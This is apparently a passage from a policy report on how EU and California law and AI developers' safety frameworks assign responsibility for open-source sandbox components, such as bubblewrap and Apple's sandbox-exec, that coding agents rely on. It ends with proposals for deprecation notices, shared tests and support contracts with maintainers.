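In July 2026, the European Commission published non-binding guidance on how it interprets the Cyber Resilience Act. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, the Act covers software that users download or install, but usually not software that runs only on the provider's servers. Claude Code and Codex are therefore probably covered when people install them, while a chatbot used through a website probably isn't. The server that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode may also be covered, because the Act includes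 remote processing that the manufacturer designed and that the product needs for one of its functions.

The word "integrating" could matter a lot for sandboxes. OpenAI ships a copy of bubblewrap inside Codex, so it clearly integrates bubblewrap. Anthropic could argue that it does not, because Claude Code's users install bubblewrap themselves. Anthropic would still have to consider the environment in which Claude Code runs when assessing the product's risks. But a company shouldn't be able to reduce its duties by leaving the user to install the most important part of the sandbox. The Commission could settle the question in its next guidance.

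### Stewards and volunteers

The Act has lighter rules for stewards, organisations such as foundations that support an open-source project over the long term without selling it. A steward must write a security policy and cooperate with the authorities. If it is involved in development, it must also report exploited flaws. Its reporting duties start in December 2027, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The authorities cannot fine stewards. The Act as first published seemed to allow some fines, but a July 2025 correction removed them.

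An individual who gives software away is neither a manufacturer nor a steward. The rules probably apply to the components in this report as follows.

| Person or organisation | Probable role under the Act |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, for Claude Code | Manufacturer |
| Apple, for macOS | Manufacturer |
| LiteLLM's company, for its paid edition | Manufacturer |
| LiteLLM's company, for its free edition | Steward |
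| Cloud Native Computing Foundation, for Open Policy Agent | Steward |
| Collabora, for bubblewrap | Unclear, since it depends on how much the project relies on the company |
| Gerhard Rieger, for socat | None, if he gives it away as an individual |
| GitHub, for hosting other people's packages on npm | None for the hosting alone |

The October 2026 attack on LiteLLM took place after manufacturers had to start reporting, but the malicious release was the free edition. If LiteLLM's company counts as a steward for that edition, it probably had no duty under the Act to report the attack. From December 2027, it probably would have to report an attack like this one, because the attackers took over systems that the company uses to develop the software.

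A separate EU law, the revised Product Liability Directive, covers compensation. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. Under the directive, a manufacturer can be liable for harm caused by a defective product even if it was not careless. This includes defects in a free component that the manufacturer built into the product, but the volunteer who wrote the component cannot be held liable. Together, the two laws make the AI company responsible without giving bubblewrap's maintainers a safety mandate.

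### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act has its own security requirement, but only for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring, education or credit decisions, so a coding agent on a programmer's laptop would not normally qualify. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to withstand attempts to exploit their flaws. Developers may use "backup or fail-safe plans" for robustness, but the article does not require safeguards to fail closed.

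The EU postponed these rules in July 2026 through an amending law (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 113*).

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a model, tool, service or component for it to sign a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The European Commission's *Article 25* shows that the July amendment changed this paragraph but kept its exemption for tools and components that anyone can get under a free and open-source licence. The exemption does not cover general-purpose AI models.

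Suppose a company sells an agent that screens job applications.

| Component | Written agreement required? |
|---|---|
| A commercial AI model | Yes |
| A general-purpose model with an open licence | Yes, although it is unclear who would sign for a model downloaded from a public site |
| Google's GKE Sandbox, a paid cloud service | Probably |
| gVisor, which the company downloads and runs itself | No |
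| Presidio and Open Policy Agent | No |

A company might need an agreement with Google if it pays Google to run gVisor, which Google develops, but not if it runs gVisor itself. The exemption depends on the licence, regardless of whether the supplier can afford to help.

For exempt components, the company still has all its duties under Article 15 but no right to information from the maintainers. It has to read the code, test it or pay someone who knows it. The European Commission's *Recital 89* says maintainers should be encouraged to document their work, but they don't have to.

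I think the exemption is right for a volunteer. If socat's author had to sign an agreement with every company that downloads it, they would probably stop publishing it. But the exemption also lets the provider build its main safeguards from parts for which nobody has promised it anything.

### Rules for frontier AI developers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework for managing the risks of their most capable models. These frameworks have treated outside software mainly as a route for stealing model weights. Anthropic's October 2024 version called for a software inventory and supply-chain security in the systems used to develop its more dangerous models. OpenAI's April 2025 version included security reviews of its more sensitive dependencies. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version set security levels for protecting weights but did not specifically address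 the components that other safeguards depend on.

Anthropic has since reorganised its framework around a safety roadmap and risk reports, with provisions for external review. No section heading in version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mentions third-party software, but a risk report would be a natural place to discuss it.

The EU published its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise safeguards that can withstand attack, and security measures that include regular software updates. Signing does not commit them to listing the outside components that each safeguard needs.

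California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that covers how they reduce catastrophic risks, protect unreleased model weights and manage the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight. To manage that last risk well, a developer would have to consider its sandboxes, but SB 53 doesn't mention third-party components. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, which the law defines mostly by serious harm, loss of control of a model or deception by a model. A sandbox that silently failed to start would not by itself count as one.

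Any of these documents could close the gap by requiring the developer to name, for each important safeguard, the outside components it needs, who maintains them and what happens if they fail. The developer could give the full list to an outside reviewer and publish only a summary, so that attackers can't use the list to find weak points.

### Who should have told the AI developers?

Anthropic and OpenAI could have known from the deprecation notice for `sandbox-exec` that Apple might remove it. They still don't know when Apple would do so or what they should use instead, and who should tell them is an open question.

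One answer is that maintainers don't owe a warning to developers whose safety controls depend on their software. In his 2022 essay *I am not a supplier*, the software engineer Thomas Depierre argued that companies have no supplier relationship with maintainers they don't pay. The licences for bubblewrap and socat support him, since both provide the software without any warranty. Maintainers also can't contact users they don't know about. But they are the first to know what they plan to remove, and a public notice takes only a few minutes. Bubblewrap's maintainers gave one before they removed setuid mode, though no contract required it.

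Others would give the whole responsibility to the company that sells the final product. The US government took this view in its 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy, which argued that liability should not fall on the open-source developer of a component inside a commercial product. On this view, Anthropic and OpenAI should find out about changes themselves and warn their users. That is reasonable on Linux, where developers discuss most changes in public. It works less well on the Mac, because outsiders may learn of Apple's plans only when a test version appears, a few months before release.

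The Linux Foundation wants shared organisations, such as its Akrites team, to do more of this work. A foundation could keep a list of the companies that use each component and send notices even when the maintainer is ill or busy. It could do this for socat or bubblewrap if their maintainers agreed, but it has no influence over what Apple removes.

The European Commission plans to list the components on which Europe depends most. But under the Cyber Resilience Act, national authorities may share what they learn from manufacturers' software bills of materials only in anonymised form, so the list could show that many products need bubblewrap without identifying the companies its maintainers should warn. A government could also require large vendors to give notice before they withdraw a critical feature. Such a rule would be useful if applied to Apple, but extending it to volunteers could drive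 away those who never asked to maintain critical infrastructure.

Ingo Schwarze, the mandoc developer who removed his program's Mac sandbox, would like Apple to provide something better. He wrote that he might support a replacement if free software distributed as source code could use it. OpenSSH's Damien Miller also asked whether any Apple developers wanted to help. Schwarze has been in touch with developers at other operating systems, including SUSE and Fedora, so Apple's silence is not standard across the industry. Vendors can choose to build features for agents, as Microsoft has with MXC, though it is still a preview.

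The most workable approach is to divide the responsibility. Whoever decides to withdraw a feature should publish the decision with a date, because nobody else knows it in advance. The AI developer should watch for such notices and warn its own users, because only the developer knows which safeguards would break. A vendor that sells the operating system can reasonably be expected to also offer a replacement before it removes the old feature.

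The law does not yet clearly require manufacturers to give notice before they remove an interface from a product they still support. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, they must tell buyers when security support for a product will end, and must warn users before going out of business if they can no longer comply. Neither duty covers the removal of a single interface. The suggested checks on components would also miss a planned removal, because macOS gets regular security updates whether or not Apple plans to remove `sandbox-exec`.

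### Arrangements that could work now

The easiest step is for AI developers to tell maintainers that they use a component. Bubblewrap's README does not mention any AI agents. Many open-source projects keep a public list of users, and a list for Bubblewrap that included Claude Code and Codex would at least show its maintainers whom a change might affect.

Notices about withdrawn features can go on a public mailing list, since they contain nothing secret. For security flaws, however, Linux distributions already have a private list, where they can learn of a flaw up to 14 days before the public does and prepare a fix. OpenAI has a good argument for early notice of flaws in bubblewrap, because it ships its own copy and has to fix it, but Anthropic's case is weaker because its users normally get bubblewrap from their distribution. Each new member of the list also makes a leak more likely, so early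 notice should probably be limited to companies that have to prepare a fix themselves.

AI developers could also contribute tests. If bubblewrap's automatic tests included the arguments that Claude Code and Codex pass to it, the maintainers would see immediately when a planned change broke either agent. They could still make the change, but they would know whom to warn. The AI companies would have to keep these tests up to date to avoid adding to the maintainers' work.

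A support contract gives stronger protection because it creates a duty. It should specify terms such as 12 months' notice of a removal and a reply to urgent reports within two working days. A company could sign it with the maintainers, a consultancy that employs them, or a Linux distributor that already sells long-term support.

Maintainers may worry that taking money will make them manufacturers under the Cyber Resilience Act. Under the Commission's guidance, according to Orrick, selling support or consulting separately does not by itself count as placing the software on the market. Donations don't normally count either, unless they are in effect a price for access. But under the Act itself, support fees that exceed actual costs can be a sign of commercial activity, so a maintainer should get legal advice before signing a large contract.

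Under the European Union's rules, regular payments from companies that build a component into their products are a sign that the component is intended for commercial use. An organisation that plays a main role in keeping the component going could then become a steward, which would bring some paperwork but no fines. An individual maintainer would not become a steward.

### Would AI companies take over the projects?

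AI companies could also ask for seats on the committees that run these projects, where they would hear about changes early and could explain what agents need. But they might steer the projects away from other users' needs. Flatpak's developers, for example, want desktop applications to keep working, while an AI company may want stricter limits, faster startup or support for unusual folder layouts. If the AI company pays most of the maintainers, its requests will probably come first, even if nobody intends that.

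Ubuntu's restriction on user namespaces illustrates how giving AI companies a veto could go wrong. Ubuntu's developers refused to give bubblewrap a general exception because malware could have used it too. An AI company with a veto might have insisted on the exception. The profile Ubuntu eventually adopted was better for both groups, and the AI companies did not need formal power to get it.

Projects can accept help without giving up control. Kubernetes limits how many members of its steering committee can work for the same company, and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation separates the board that handles its budget from the committee that oversees technical work. A project as small as bubblewrap needs less structure. It could let AI developers comment on planned changes without giving them a veto, publish the terms of any support contract, and keep at least one maintainer whom no AI company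 pays.
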